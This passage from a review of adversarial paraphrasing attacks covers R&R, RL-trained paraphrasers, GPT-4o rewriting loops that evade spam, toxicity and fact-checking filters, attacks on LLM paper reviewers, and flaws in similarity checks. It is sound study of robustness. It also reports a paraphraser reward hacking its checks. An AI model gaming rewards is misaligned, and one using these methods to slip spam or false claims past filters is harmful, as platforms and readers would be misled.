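| Yelp, LSTM | 96.4% | 29.2% | 30.0% |

The combined attack did better in five of the six cases, both because it paraphrases sentences and because it chooses words better. It uses the victim model's gradients to find the most sensitive words and tries up to five replacements together.

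A better comparison is between the attack with and without its sentence stage. On Yelp, replacing up to 10% of the words fooled the LSTM on only about 5% of reviews. Paraphrasing up to 60% of the sentences first raised that to almost 60% of reviews. Some improvement was inevitable because the second version changed far more of the text, but this increase is very large.

Five people then labelled 60 texts, half of them altered. By majority vote, they gave the correct label to all the altered Yelp reviews, 80% of the altered emails and 50% of the altered news items. Each percentage is probably based on about ten texts. The 50% for news is no better than guessing, but the cause may be the task rather than the attack, since people often can't tell whether a news story is fake. *R&R* left fake news out of its own test of labels for that reason.

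### Searching with a score

R&R, short for "rewrite and rollback", makes many small random changes and keeps or undoes each one before making the next, so it doesn't need ready-made paraphrases. Its predecessor, RewritingSampler by Xu and colleagues, sampled new words from BERT in much the same way but always accepted them.

In each step, R&R picks three neighbouring words at random and replaces them with two, three or four blanks. It fills each blank with a word sampled from BERT's predictions, favouring words whose vectors are close to the meaning that the blanks removed. It then calculates a critique score for the new text $u$, which depends on its fluency, its similarity to the original $x$ and the victim's prediction:

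$$\begin{aligned} C(u) = \ & 5\,\min\!\left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(u)}{\text{PPL}(x)},\, 0\right) \\ &+ 20\,\min\big(\cos(H(u), H(x)) - 0.95,\, 0\big) \\ &+ 2\,\min\!\left(\max_{y' \ne y} \log F_{y'}(u) - \log F_y(u),\, 0\right) \end{aligned}$$

Here $H$ is the Universal Sentence Encoder and $F_y(u)$ is the victim model's probability for the correct class. Each line is a penalty of zero or less. The first penalises text with higher perplexity than the original, the second penalises a similarity score below 0.95, and the third applies as long as the victim still classifies the text correctly. A perfect result scores 0. A 20% rise in perplexity lowers the score by one point, as does a similarity score of 0.90.

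To decide whether to move from the current text $u$ to the new text $\hat{u}$, R&R calculates

$$\alpha = \exp\big(C(\hat{u}) - C(u)\big)$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, R&R accepts the change. Otherwise it accepts with probability $\alpha$.

Suppose the original is a negative film review with a perplexity of 50, and R&R has already changed a few words. The table shows the current text and two possible next steps, with invented numbers:

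| | Perplexity | Similarity | Probability of "negative" | The three penalties | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | 55 | 0.94 | 90% | −0.50, −0.20, −4.39 | −5.09 |
| Candidate A | 60 | 0.92 | 70% | −1.00, −0.60, −1.69 | −3.29 |
| Candidate B | 50 | 0.95 | 94% | 0, 0, −5.50 | −5.50 |

Candidate A is less fluent and less similar, but it makes the classifier much less confident. Its score is 1.80 higher, so $\alpha = e^{1.80} \approx 6$ and R&R accepts it. Candidate B repairs the text but makes the classifier more confident in the correct answer. Its score is 0.41 lower, which gives $\alpha \approx 0.66$, so R&R accepts it about two times in three.

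A greedy attack would always reject candidate B. By accepting some worse candidates, R&R can find edits that work only in combination, which greedy search tends to miss. In tests on two datasets, a version that accepted only improvements did worse. The version that never undid needless edits also did worse than the versions that undid them, because its text drifted too far from the original to pass the similarity check.

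*R&R* reports success only for texts with a similarity score above 0.95. Against BERT, the results were as follows. The last two columns show how far human raters agreed that the text still belonged to its original class, where 1 means agreement, 0.5 "not sure" and 0 disagreement:

| Dataset | TextFooler, success | CLARE, success | R&R, success | CLARE, label | R&R, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
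| News topics | 16.8% | 28.8% | 54.1% | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews | 26.0% | 48.4% | 63.4% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Types of question | 1.8% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Hate speech | 30.6% | 31.0% | 55.3% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Fake news | 29.9% | 48.9% | 57.0% | not rated | not rated |

On average, R&R beat CLARE by 16.2 percentage points against BERT, 12.8 against RoBERTa and 14.0 against FastText, a much simpler classifier. The test favours R&R, because R&R's search penalises any text with a similarity below 0.95 and measures similarity with the same encoder as the test. But R&R also led at most of the looser thresholds, so this advantage can't explain the whole gap.

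Raters scored R&R's texts between 3.48 and 4.12 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, depending on the dataset. Only the news items reached the average of 4 that Morris and colleagues require. For hate speech, R&R did worse than CLARE on meaning, fluency and label. *R&R* suggests that the automatic measures of fluency and similarity work badly on tweets.

These gains are weak evidence for rewriting whole sentences. In one film review, R&R changed only "the impressive cast list" to "this impressive cast list". In another text, it changed "go back under your rock" to "go back under the rock", which switched the classifier's label from toxic to harmless. The similarity threshold is so strict that most of the sentence has to stay the same. *R&R* groups the attack with word-level methods in its review of earlier work. R&R is probably better described as an improved search for small edits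 that can change several neighbouring words at once if necessary.

### Training the rewriter

R&R starts its search from scratch for every text. An attacker who expects to attack many texts can instead train a paraphraser to produce adversarial texts directly. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which scores each of the paraphraser's outputs with a number called a reward and adjusts the paraphraser to make high-reward outputs more likely.

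Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, did this with a paraphraser based on T5. For an original $x$ and a paraphrase $x'$, the reward is

$$r(x, x') = \max\big(0,\ \min(10,\ 35\,\delta(x, x')\,V(x, x'))\big), \qquad V(x, x') = F_y(x) - F_y(x')$$

$V$ is the fall in the victim model's confidence in the correct class. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every check and 0 if it fails any. A paraphrase that lowers the confidence from 95% to 80% earns $35 \times 0.15 = 5.25$ if it passes and 0 if it fails.

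The reward reaches its maximum of 10 once the classifier's confidence in the correct label has fallen by about 29 percentage points. A paraphrase that lowers this confidence from 95% to 66% therefore gets the same reward as one that lowers it to 5%, even though the classifier is still right at 66%. The low cap may make training steadier, but it also means the reward doesn't directly measure whether the attack worked.

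The checks use small language models and a few simple rules:

- An entailment model must give a probability below 20% that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The similarity score must be at least 0.8.
- A model that judges grammar must give a probability of at least 50% that the sentence is acceptable.
- The lengths of the two texts must differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The paraphrase must not begin or end with a contrast word such as "however", unless the original does.

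The entailment check tests only for contradictions, so a paraphrase can lose information and still pass. Training also penalizes the model for diverging too far from the original paraphraser, to keep its output coherent.

Roth and colleagues added the last two checks after the model had earned high rewards in ways they didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. One of their reviews says that the film Safe Conduct "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The model sometimes shortened such a review to "safe conduct." and sometimes put "although" at the start and "nonetheless" at the end. It also added phone numbers, repeated "and", switched a few words into French and wrote "fails to fail to hit".

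Adding "however" worked because it softens a sentence whatever its sentiment. The word contradicts nothing and barely affects the similarity score, so the checks on meaning were unlikely to reject it. The trick isn't obviously cheating by the usual definition of an adversarial text, because a reader will still call a review negative if it says that a film fails to entertain, "however". Roth and colleagues banned it to get more interesting paraphrases, but a spammer would have no reason to avoid it. Cutting the review to "safe conduct." is a much more serious failure, because readers couldn't tell what the reviewer thought.

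At test time, the model writes 48 paraphrases of each text and the attack succeeds if any of them passes the checks and fools the victim. Roth and colleagues used short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and sentences from financial news, and made the word-level attacks obey the same checks:

| Attack | Film reviews, success | Queries | Financial news, success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training | 14.5% | 48 | 11.3% | 48 |
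| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| Strongest word-level attack | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

Roth and colleagues report lower figures for the trained paraphraser in the running text of the paper, 61.9% and 82.0%, and don't explain the difference. The results also varied widely between training runs, and they chose the best of three. Even with the lower figures, training made a large difference.

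Training also made the paraphrases less likely to keep the original sentiment. Three of the paper's co-authors compared altered financial sentences with their originals, without knowing which attack had produced them, and judged whether the sentiment was the same. They judged it the same for 100% of the texts from the untrained paraphraser, 59% from the trained one and 50% from the strongest word-level attack. The sample had only 41 original sentences, so the difference between 59% and 50% could easily be chance. The fall from 100% to 59% is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that the model partly learned to change the sentiment in ways the checks missed.

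This may not matter much to an attacker who reads the output. For financial news, an average of 27.6 of the 48 paraphrases passed the checks and fooled the victim model, so the attacker could choose a good one. Word-level attacks normally return only one text.

Kassem and Saad took a similar approach with TPRL, short for "targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning", although they wanted to improve classifiers, not evade them. They first trained FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google had trained to follow instructions, to write varied paraphrases. From about 560,000 sentence pairs, they discarded those that shared too many words, kept too much of the same word order or differed too much in meaning, which left 96,073. They then trained the model further with the reward

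$$r(x, x') = 0.5\,\big(1 - F_y(x')\big) + 0.5\,\text{MI}(x, x')$$

Mutual implication (MI) is the average of an entailment model's probabilities that $x$ entails $x'$ and that $x'$ entails $x$. Kassem and Saad prefer it to ordinary similarity scores because those scores can be high for "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop", although neither sentence follows from the other.

Testing whether each text implies the other is stricter than looking for contradictions, but the reward adds the scores for preserving meaning and fooling the classifier, without requiring both. A perfect paraphrase that leaves the classifier fully confident gets a reward of 0.5, the same as an unrelated sentence that fools the classifier completely. After training, Kassem and Saad therefore discard texts with a mutual implication score below 0.5. This filter still keeps some texts that lose information, because a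 score of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other averages 0.5.

The balance seems to have worked fairly well. One of TPRL's outputs changed "william shatner as a pompous professor is the sole bright spot" to "the only bright spot of the movie is william shatner in a pompous professor". The ending has a grammatical error, but the opinion is the same. In the human test where StyleAdv did badly, 26 of TPRL's 36 texts (72%) kept their sentiment.

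A version of BERT correctly classified 34.8% of TPRL's texts, compared with 64.4% of texts from the same paraphraser without reinforcement learning. StyleAdv reduced its accuracy slightly further, to 30.6%, but the human test suggests that many of the answers counted as wrong were actually right. The training doesn't always succeed, and on the hate speech dataset the model never learned to attack BERT effectively.

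### What the attacker must know, and how many queries it takes

Lei and colleagues' attack needs the most access, because its word stage uses gradients from inside the model. The figures for queries in this table come from each paper's settings:

| Attack | What the attacker must see | Queries for each text | Queries for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | Label | Up to 10 | None |
| StyleAdv | Label | 1 for each paraphrase, up to a chosen limit | None |
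| Lei and colleagues' attack | Probabilities, and gradients for the word stage | Up to 15 for each sentence in each round, plus the word stage | None |
| R&R | Probabilities | Up to 10,000, plus those for undoing edits | None |
| Roth and colleagues' attack | Probabilities | 48 | Up to about 146,000 for each pass through the film reviews |
| TPRL | Probabilities | 1 for each paraphrase | About 208,000 for SST-2 |

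R&R works on 50 copies of a text for up to 200 steps, but it usually stops much earlier, once half the copies fool the victim model. An attack on a film review took 15.8 seconds on average, compared with 14.4 seconds for CLARE and 0.45 for TextFooler. R&R's attacker also needs some unlabelled text of the same kind as the text being attacked, to adapt BERT to it.

The trained attacks make nearly all their queries during training, before the first real attack. Roth and colleagues trained on 2,972 film reviews. In each pass, the model writes one paraphrase of every review to learn from and 48 more to update its estimate of the average reward, and each paraphrase may need a query. The figure for TPRL assumes one query for each of SST-2's 6,920 training reviews in each of thirty passes.

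Roth and colleagues call their advantage over word-level attacks "staggering", but their comparison leaves out these training queries. On film reviews, the trained paraphraser uses 928 fewer queries per text than the strongest word-level attack. An attacker would have to attack about 157 texts to make up for a single training pass, and training could take up to 100 passes. A developer testing their own classifier can easily run this many queries. A spammer querying someone else's filter would probably have to train against a local copy and hope that the paraphrases also fool the real filter, as those from MAYA's trained agent largely did.

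## How do large language models fare as rewriters and as targets?

A large language model can paraphrase without further training, so an attacker who uses one doesn't need a parser or a training run. They describe the task in ordinary language, test the result on the victim model and ask for another version if it fails. The two attacks below that work this way make at most about ten attempts per text, whereas a trained paraphraser can use more than 100,000 queries before its first real attack.

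Language models are also victims now, because people use them to filter messages, check facts and review papers. The ones attacked in the studies below were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-3.1, Qwen2-VL-72B and Perplexity's Sonar. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the success rates may not hold for the best models of late 2026. (Rewording a request can also change whether a safety-trained model refuses it, which is a different problem from misjudging a text.)

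### The prompted loop

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, built their attack from two copies of GPT-4o. It works like this:

1. The first copy gets the original text and a set of instructions, and writes a new version.
2. Four automatic checks test whether the new version keeps the meaning and reads well.
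3. The victim judges the new version. The attacker sees only its answer, "true" or "false".
4. If the new version passes every check and the victim gets it wrong, the attack ends. Otherwise the second copy reads the earlier versions and their results, revises the instructions, and the loop starts again.

The attacker gives up after ten rounds. From the sixth round on, the rewriter samples words more randomly, which should produce more varied versions.

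A new version $x'$ counts as a success if all of these hold:

$$\begin{aligned} &\cos(H(x'), H(x)) \ge 0.61, \qquad \text{BERTScore}(x', x) \ge 0.77, \\ &\text{Same}(x', x) = 1, \qquad \text{Coherent}(x') = 1, \qquad F(x') \ne y \end{aligned}$$

$H$ is the sentence encoder MPNet. BERTScore measures similarity by matching the word vectors of the two texts instead of comparing one vector per text. "Same" is GPT-4o's yes-or-no answer on whether the main claim is unchanged, and "Coherent" is a similar answer from GPT-4o-mini on grammar and readability.

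The prompt does work that earlier attacks gave to separate components, such as PLAT's parser, SCPN's list of syntactic templates and R&R's hand-built score. Revising the instructions also replaces reinforcement learning, which Bethany and colleagues rejected because ten yes-or-no answers are far too few to train on.

A bare label still doesn't show how close a failed rewrite came to succeeding. If the victim first searches for evidence and then judges it, the label also doesn't show which step the rewrite disturbed. A new difficulty is that one of the automatic checks on meaning uses the same model as the rewriter.

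### Spam, abuse and false claims

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer loop called Dynamic Deceptor. The same language model, with a different prompt for each step, generates a possible reason for the victim model's answer, turns that reason into instructions, rewrites the text, and rates its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. Another version, Static Deceptor, uses less computation because it skips the first two steps and gives the rewriter fixed instructions and feedback. Both allow up to eight rounds of feedback.

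The victims, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, classified texts from a prompt without any special training. Sultana and colleagues attacked only harmful texts that the victim had caught, and tried to make them pass as harmless. In the first three columns of results, the victim and the attacker are the same model:

| Texts | GPT-4o, full loop | GPT-4o, cheaper loop | Llama, full loop | GPT-4o attacking Llama |
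|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 53.1% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 53.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 60.9% |

For comparison, Sultana and colleagues ran PromptAttack, an earlier method that prompts a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without adapting to the particular text. It never succeeded on more than 1.2% of texts, even though they had removed two of its filters. Unguided changes therefore rarely worked against these victim models, and an attacker had to use feedback or at least target what made the text look harmful.

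The more elaborate part of the loop, guessing at the reasons for the victim's output, added less. With GPT-4o, it doubled the success rate on spam text messages but made little difference elsewhere, and it raised the cost from 1.5 to 7 cents per text. When Llama attacked itself on spam, the cheaper loop without this step did better than the full one, but many of its outputs were short fragments of the original message that Llama had still rated as very similar to it.

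Llama's poor judgement of similarity probably also explains the last column, where GPT-4o fooled Llama less often than Llama fooled itself, even though GPT-4o is the better writer. GPT-4o may have rejected rewrites that Llama would have accepted. This explanation is simpler than Sultana and colleagues' conclusion that success depends on how well the attacker's model generates text.

The loop is most useful for spam. One message told readers to call a freephone number for an "important customer service announcement". The rewritten version was a polite note about changes to the reader's monthly bill, with the same phone number. The rewrite invents a subscription, but this doesn't matter to the spammer as long as people call.

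The result for hateful tweets is the highest in the GPT-4o columns, but it may be the least informative. Sultana and colleagues read the output and found that abusive texts had often become less aggressive, so the victim model may have been right to classify them as not abusive. They also found that texts which had fooled GPT-4o fooled smaller classifiers between 68% and 100% of the time. The models may share a weakness, but some of these texts may also no longer be abusive, in which case any good classifier should pass them.

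### Similarity as a dial

The attacker decides how high the similarity rating must be. Sultana and colleagues describe this threshold as a knob. Turning it up keeps the new text closer to the original but leaves the rewriter fewer ways to fool the victim in the rounds available. They tested minimum ratings of 5 and 7:

| Texts | GPT-4o, at least 5 | GPT-4o, at least 7 | Llama, at least 5 | Llama, at least 7 |
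|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 48.5% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 40.6% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 94.6% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Toxic comments | 73.0% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| False political claims | 70.9% | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |

The trade-off appears in five of the eight comparisons. Success rose slightly in two, which Sultana and colleagues attribute to random variation in the output. They are probably right, because GPT-4o's results for toxic comments and false claims were about six points higher in the main experiment, which used the same threshold of 7. Each set has about 100 texts, and most of the differences in the table are no larger than that six-point gap.

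Llama never gave a rating of 3, 4 or 5 on the ten-point scale, so any threshold from 3 to 6 has the same effect for Llama. The main experiment used a threshold of 6 for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, but a 7 from one model may not be equivalent to a 7 from the other.

### Fact-checking systems

Bethany and colleagues attacked multi-part systems that look for evidence about a political claim and decide whether it is true. They used 500 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, most of them false, and tried to reverse the system's answer in either direction.

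| System | Evidence and model | Accuracy, unaltered | Best word- or character-level attack | Fixed instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | Google search, GPT-4o-mini | 82.4% | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ICL | Google search, Qwen2-VL-72B | 71.2% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Perplexity | Live web search, Sonar | 86.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ClaimBuster | Keyword matching | 61.0% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

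These target systems weren't strong even before the attack. About 85% of the claims were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have done better than every system except Perplexity.

The 97.0% for ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords, is also easy to misread. When ClaimBuster couldn't match a reworded claim, it often reported that it had too little information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as a wrong answer. Failing to match a reworded claim is a weakness in a fact-checker, but it doesn't mean that ClaimBuster rated the claim as true.

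They link the differences between systems to how each one finds evidence, how closely it ties the search to the judgement, and how accurate it is on unaltered claims. But the four systems differ in all of these ways, and in the language model they use, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Accuracy in particular is a poor guide to robustness, since Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool.

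The comparison with word-level attacks is even weaker. TextFooler and the others need probabilities, which these systems don't return, so Bethany and colleagues ran them against a stand-in, a RoBERTa classifier trained on similar claims, while the rewriter queried the real system each time. The word-level attacks were also limited to ten queries, when TextFooler normally uses hundreds.

Bethany and colleagues argue that rewriting a sentence works better than replacing words, because the version with fixed instructions does no optimisation and still beats the word-level attacks by a wide margin. But that version also gets up to ten tries against the real system, so the result doesn't establish their claim. It does show that most of the success doesn't depend on revising the instructions.

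Revising them added between 2.0 and 10.2 percentage points. The gain was largest for ICL, but Perplexity was harder to fool, which doesn't quite fit Bethany and colleagues' claim that revision helps most against the most robust targets. Between 60 and 75% of the success came in the first four rounds. Attacking a claim cost 30 to 50 cents and took 45 to 90 seconds.

The successful rewrites lengthened the average claim from 103 characters to between 132 and 159, and raised its reading level from about eighth grade to college. They also used words such as "reportedly", "might" and "potentially" more often than the original claims did.

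Hedging might change the correct label here, though it rarely does for a restaurant review. If a senator never said something, "the senator said it" is false, but "the senator reportedly might have said it" is much harder to call false. No person rated the successful rewrites, so some of the 40.3% may be cases where the model correctly judged a weaker claim.

### People against a model

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (October 2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues asked people and a language model to paraphrase personal stories so that a lie detector would classify them differently. Some of the stories were memories, and others were invented by people who had seen only a summary of someone else's memory.

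The detector was ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. The researchers had trained it on such stories, and it was right 78% of the time. They used only stories that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. People and the language model each had up to ten attempts, and had to keep the meaning, the grammar and roughly the length. After each attempt, the attacker saw the detector's answer and confidence.

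The model was Llama 3.3, chosen because it did better than Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 in a preliminary comparison. The final analysis covered 223 human attacks and 278 by Llama:

| Goal | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story pass as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

When disguising inventions, Llama also reached its best result in fewer attempts than people did, averaging 2.4 to their 4.2. In the earlier word-substitution experiment by Mozes and colleagues, by contrast, people needed far fewer queries than the program.

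The changes in language help explain why Llama was so one-sided. Pfründer and colleagues measured 30 features of each text before and after the attack. One of them, the reality-monitoring score, adds up words for perception, place, time and feeling and subtracts words for thinking. According to the theory behind it, memories of real events contain more sensory detail and fewer signs of mental effort. These are the average changes:

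| Feature | People, to sound true | People, to sound invented | Llama, to sound true | Llama, to sound invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality-monitoring score | +0.81 | −2.96 | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| Share of words for thinking, in points | −0.91 | +1.93 | −1.36 | −2.32 |
| School grade needed to read the text | +4.03 | +1.95 | +7.13 | +8.95 |
| Number of sentences | −3.60 | −0.77 | −4.87 | −3.55 |

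People changed the first two features in opposite directions depending on whether they wanted a story to look true or invented. Llama made much the same changes for both goals, and those changes happened to make stories look truthful to the detector. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 were also better at making invented stories look true than at making true stories look invented, although the gap was smaller for Qwen.

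Pfründer and colleagues also had Llama paraphrase the stories again without any mention of lies. With this plain paraphrasing, 35.4% of the invented stories passed as true, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt of the real attack. The instruction to deceive therefore helped, but a good part of Llama's success came from paraphrasing alone. A person who uses a language model to tidy up the English in an invented story might fool this detector by accident.

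For true stories, the first attempt failed almost every time with either instruction. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest and helpful may leave them without a sense of how deceptive language sounds. That is possible, but the results may have more to do with this one detector. Its accuracy was only 51 to 59% on four other collections of lies and truths, so it had apparently learned to recognize invented stories in one dataset rather than lies in general.

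In this study, unlike in the others, a faithful paraphrase can't change the correct label, because the label depends on whether an event happened in the writer's life. But the usual definition of an adversarial text fits badly, because people are barely better than chance at spotting lies and so can't supply the correct label themselves.

Pfründer and colleagues checked validity by asking 349 other people whether each rewritten story followed realistically from a short summary of the original. People's versions scored 3.15 out of 5, Llama's 3.66 and the originals 3.56. A summary leaves out most details, though, so a smooth, generic version of a story can match it well. The researchers then removed the 70 lowest-rated human versions and none of Llama's, so the success rates for people cover only their higher-rated rewrites.

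### Language models as reviewers

In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), Lin, Chen and colleagues attacked language models that review scientific papers. The model reads a paper, writes a review and gives eight scores from 1 to 10 for qualities such as originality and clarity. The attacker tries to raise the total. Since a paper is too long to search completely, the attack first gets a review of the unaltered paper, then changes only the passages that the review echoes.

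Lin and colleagues tried existing attacks at several levels, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and StyleAdv, which here rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible. PuncAttack, which puts stray punctuation marks inside words, gives a useful comparison. The table shows results for 523 papers submitted to a machine learning conference:

| Attack | Text changed | BERTScore | GPT-4o, success | Llama-3.3, success | GPT-4o, average rise in total | GPT-4o, queries |
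|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | 0.7% | 0.9749 | 87% | 77% | 4.05 | 64 |
| TextFooler | 7.6% | 0.9885 | 92% | 85% | 4.71 | 52 |
| BERT-Attack | 13.6% | 0.9828 | 89% | 71% | 4.65 | 56 |
| StyleAdv | 131.2% | 0.8558 | 92% | 82% | 4.73 | 32 |

The results for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small-3.1 were similar, with success rates between 85% and 92% for these four attacks. The share of changed text covers only the sentences the attack altered. It can exceed 100% because Lin and colleagues divide the number of changed characters by the average length of the old and new sentences.

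These success rates are less alarming than they look, because an attack needs to raise the total, which can be as high as 80, by only one point to succeed. An average rise of 4.7 points is about 0.6 of a point on each score.

Chance could produce much of this rise. A language model may well score the same paper slightly differently each time, and the attack keeps the best result from dozens of queries. If an unaltered paper's total varied between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 50 runs would be about 4.5 points above the average. Lin and colleagues tested whether the rises were statistically significant, but such a test doesn't correct for picking the highest score. They don't report scoring the unaltered papers repeatedly, which would have shown how much of the rise was luck.

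The similarity of the results is another reason to doubt that the attacks caused most of the increase. GPT-4o's total rose by 4.05 points with a few misplaced punctuation marks and by 4.73 with whole sentences rewritten in Bible style. Such different attacks should probably have had more different effects, though GPT-4o may really be that sensitive to tiny changes.

The study offers little evidence that rewriting sentences fools language models more often than replacing words. StyleAdv, which rewrites sentences, had the same success rate against GPT-4o as TextFooler, which replaces words, and a slightly lower rate against Llama. StyleAdv's clearest advantage was that it needed fewer queries, 32 compared with TextFooler's 52 for GPT-4o.

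It also changed the text far more. Lin and colleagues consider its BERTScore of 0.8558 a sign that the meaning largely survived, but texts with little in common can also have a high BERTScore. In the same paper, pairs of human reviews of different papers averaged 0.8468, only slightly lower than the Bible-style sentences scored against their originals. Standard phrases that reviews share may have raised that average.

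## Do rewritten texts keep the original meaning?

Rewritten texts often keep their label but not their meaning. Lei and colleagues tested both by taking 100 Yelp reviews and the successful attacks that PLAT, CLARE and MAYA had made on them. Sixty volunteers rated ten reviews each, which gave six answers for every altered text:

| Attack | Sentiment kept | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| PLAT | 77.1% | 39.8% |
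| CLARE | 49.8% | 33.3% |
| MAYA | 53.5% | Under 40% |

PLAT beat CLARE by 27 points on sentiment but by only 6.5 on meaning. This fits how PLAT's filter works, because a change of fact can pass if it suits both classes equally well. Suppose PLAT changed "clam chowder" to "onion soup" in the negative review. The complaint would now be about a different dish, but onion soup appears in good and bad reviews alike, so the filter's ratio would be close to 1. With 5,000 fillings to choose from, many such changes will have a ratio just above 1.

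The volunteers' questionnaire includes a review of a sushi restaurant that opens with "I love this place so much". A rewritten version, which appears to be PLAT's, opens with "I can't recommend Tacos too much". A reader would probably still take this as praise, but for tacos instead of the sushi restaurant.

The figures probably understate slightly how often the rewritten texts keep their meaning. The questionnaire showed the changed words in bold and allowed only yes-or-no answers. A volunteer who took the question literally would have to say no to "also somewhat plummeted", although the complaint is only slightly weaker. Lei and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers agreed with one another.

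Lei and colleagues' human evaluation also doesn't show that changing phrases preserves meaning better than changing words. CLARE was the only word-level attack they included in it, and readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' larger study could barely identify the correct labels of CLARE's texts. TextFooler did much better in that study, but Lei and colleagues' human evaluation didn't include it.

### Why similarity scores mislead

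PLAT sets no minimum similarity score. Adding one might remove the most extreme changes, but it wouldn't reliably preserve the meaning, because a rewrite that reverses the meaning can score high and a faithful one can score low.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a measured example. A long sentence about research grants says that "additional funding may be available" in 2001. These are the scores from SONAR, a sentence encoder from Meta, after two small changes:

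| Change | Same meaning? | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| "may be available" becomes "may very well be available" | Almost | 0.96 |
| Negating the sentence | No | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.95, a filter would accept both changes. With 0.97 it would accept only the negation, and with 0.99 it would accept neither. No threshold would accept the harmless change and reject the negation.

The sentence's length is part of the reason, since one small word among more than forty has little effect on the vector. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that the usual definition of similarity in this research depends mainly on topic, which a sentence and its negation share.

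Encoders differ a great deal in this respect, as Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, found when they tested 60 of them. They took 1,000 Reddit comments and made several versions of each. For "You do not know how much that boosted my self-esteem right now", one version replaced "boosted" with "increased", another replaced it with "lowered", and a third removed the "not". The results depended mostly on what the encoder had learned from:

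- Encoders trained only on questions and their answers barely reacted to negation. This makes sense, because "yes, it is" and "no, it isn't" are both answers to the same question.
- Encoders trained on paraphrases and entailment data reacted strongly to negations and antonyms, apart from one very small model.
- Encoders trained on every available dataset, 1.17 billion pairs in all, were insensitive again. Most of them gave the negated sentence a higher score than the sentence with a synonym. Entailment data made up only 0.24% of what they had learned from.

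The MPNet encoder that Bethany and colleagues used to check their rewritten claims belongs to the last group, so their other checks have to reject most of the reversed claims.

Better training can fix part of this. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) trained the same MPNet encoder on examples of negation, and its scores then correlated at 0.72 with human ratings on the paper's own test set. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists two other small edits that change what a sentence claims: attaching a description to the wrong thing, and swapping who did what to whom. For example, "The tenant sued the landlord" and "The landlord sued the tenant" contain exactly the same words. Sentence-level attacks are more likely to make such mistakes than word substitution attacks, because they move words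 around. As the 2026 paper's title indicates, training an encoder to notice these differences makes it generalise less well when searching for documents.

The opposite error, a low similarity score for a faithful rewrite, is a bigger problem for anyone who takes a threshold from work on word substitution. *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025) measured how similar paraphrased database questions were to the originals. In one dataset, the middle half of the scores fell between 0.77 and 0.86, and experts found that paraphrases scoring above 0.6 kept the original meaning. The 0.95 threshold in *R&R* would have rejected at least three quarters of that dataset, as would the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues recommend for word substitution.

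Those thresholds apply to different encoders, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, Chiang and Lee found that news items with up to ten random words in them scored roughly 0.80 or more, and 0.80 is about the average for these faithful paraphrases. A score of 0.80 can therefore mean a good paraphrase or a ruined news item, depending on how much of the original wording is left.

In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), every encoder tested gave higher average similarity scores to sentences altered with negations or antonyms than to pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. The sample was very small, and the paper calls the result preliminary.

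*PTEB* (2025) offers broader evidence that encoders handle rewording badly. It used language models to paraphrase the texts in 20 standard datasets for testing encoders. The encoders' average results got worse on 18 of them, although human raters judged the paraphrases very close in meaning to the originals.

Xu and colleagues provide some evidence for similarity scores in *Elephant in the Room*, where the scores broadly agreed with human judgements of whether altered reviews were good paraphrases. But they compared the averages of three word-level attacks of very different quality. A score that ranks attacks correctly can still be wrong about many individual texts, which are what a filter has to judge.

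### Comparing the checks

An attacker or researcher can choose among at least five checks on meaning, and each has different gaps:

| Check | What it rejects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity score | Rewrites that move to another topic, and many faithful rewrites too | Negations, swapped roles, changed numbers |
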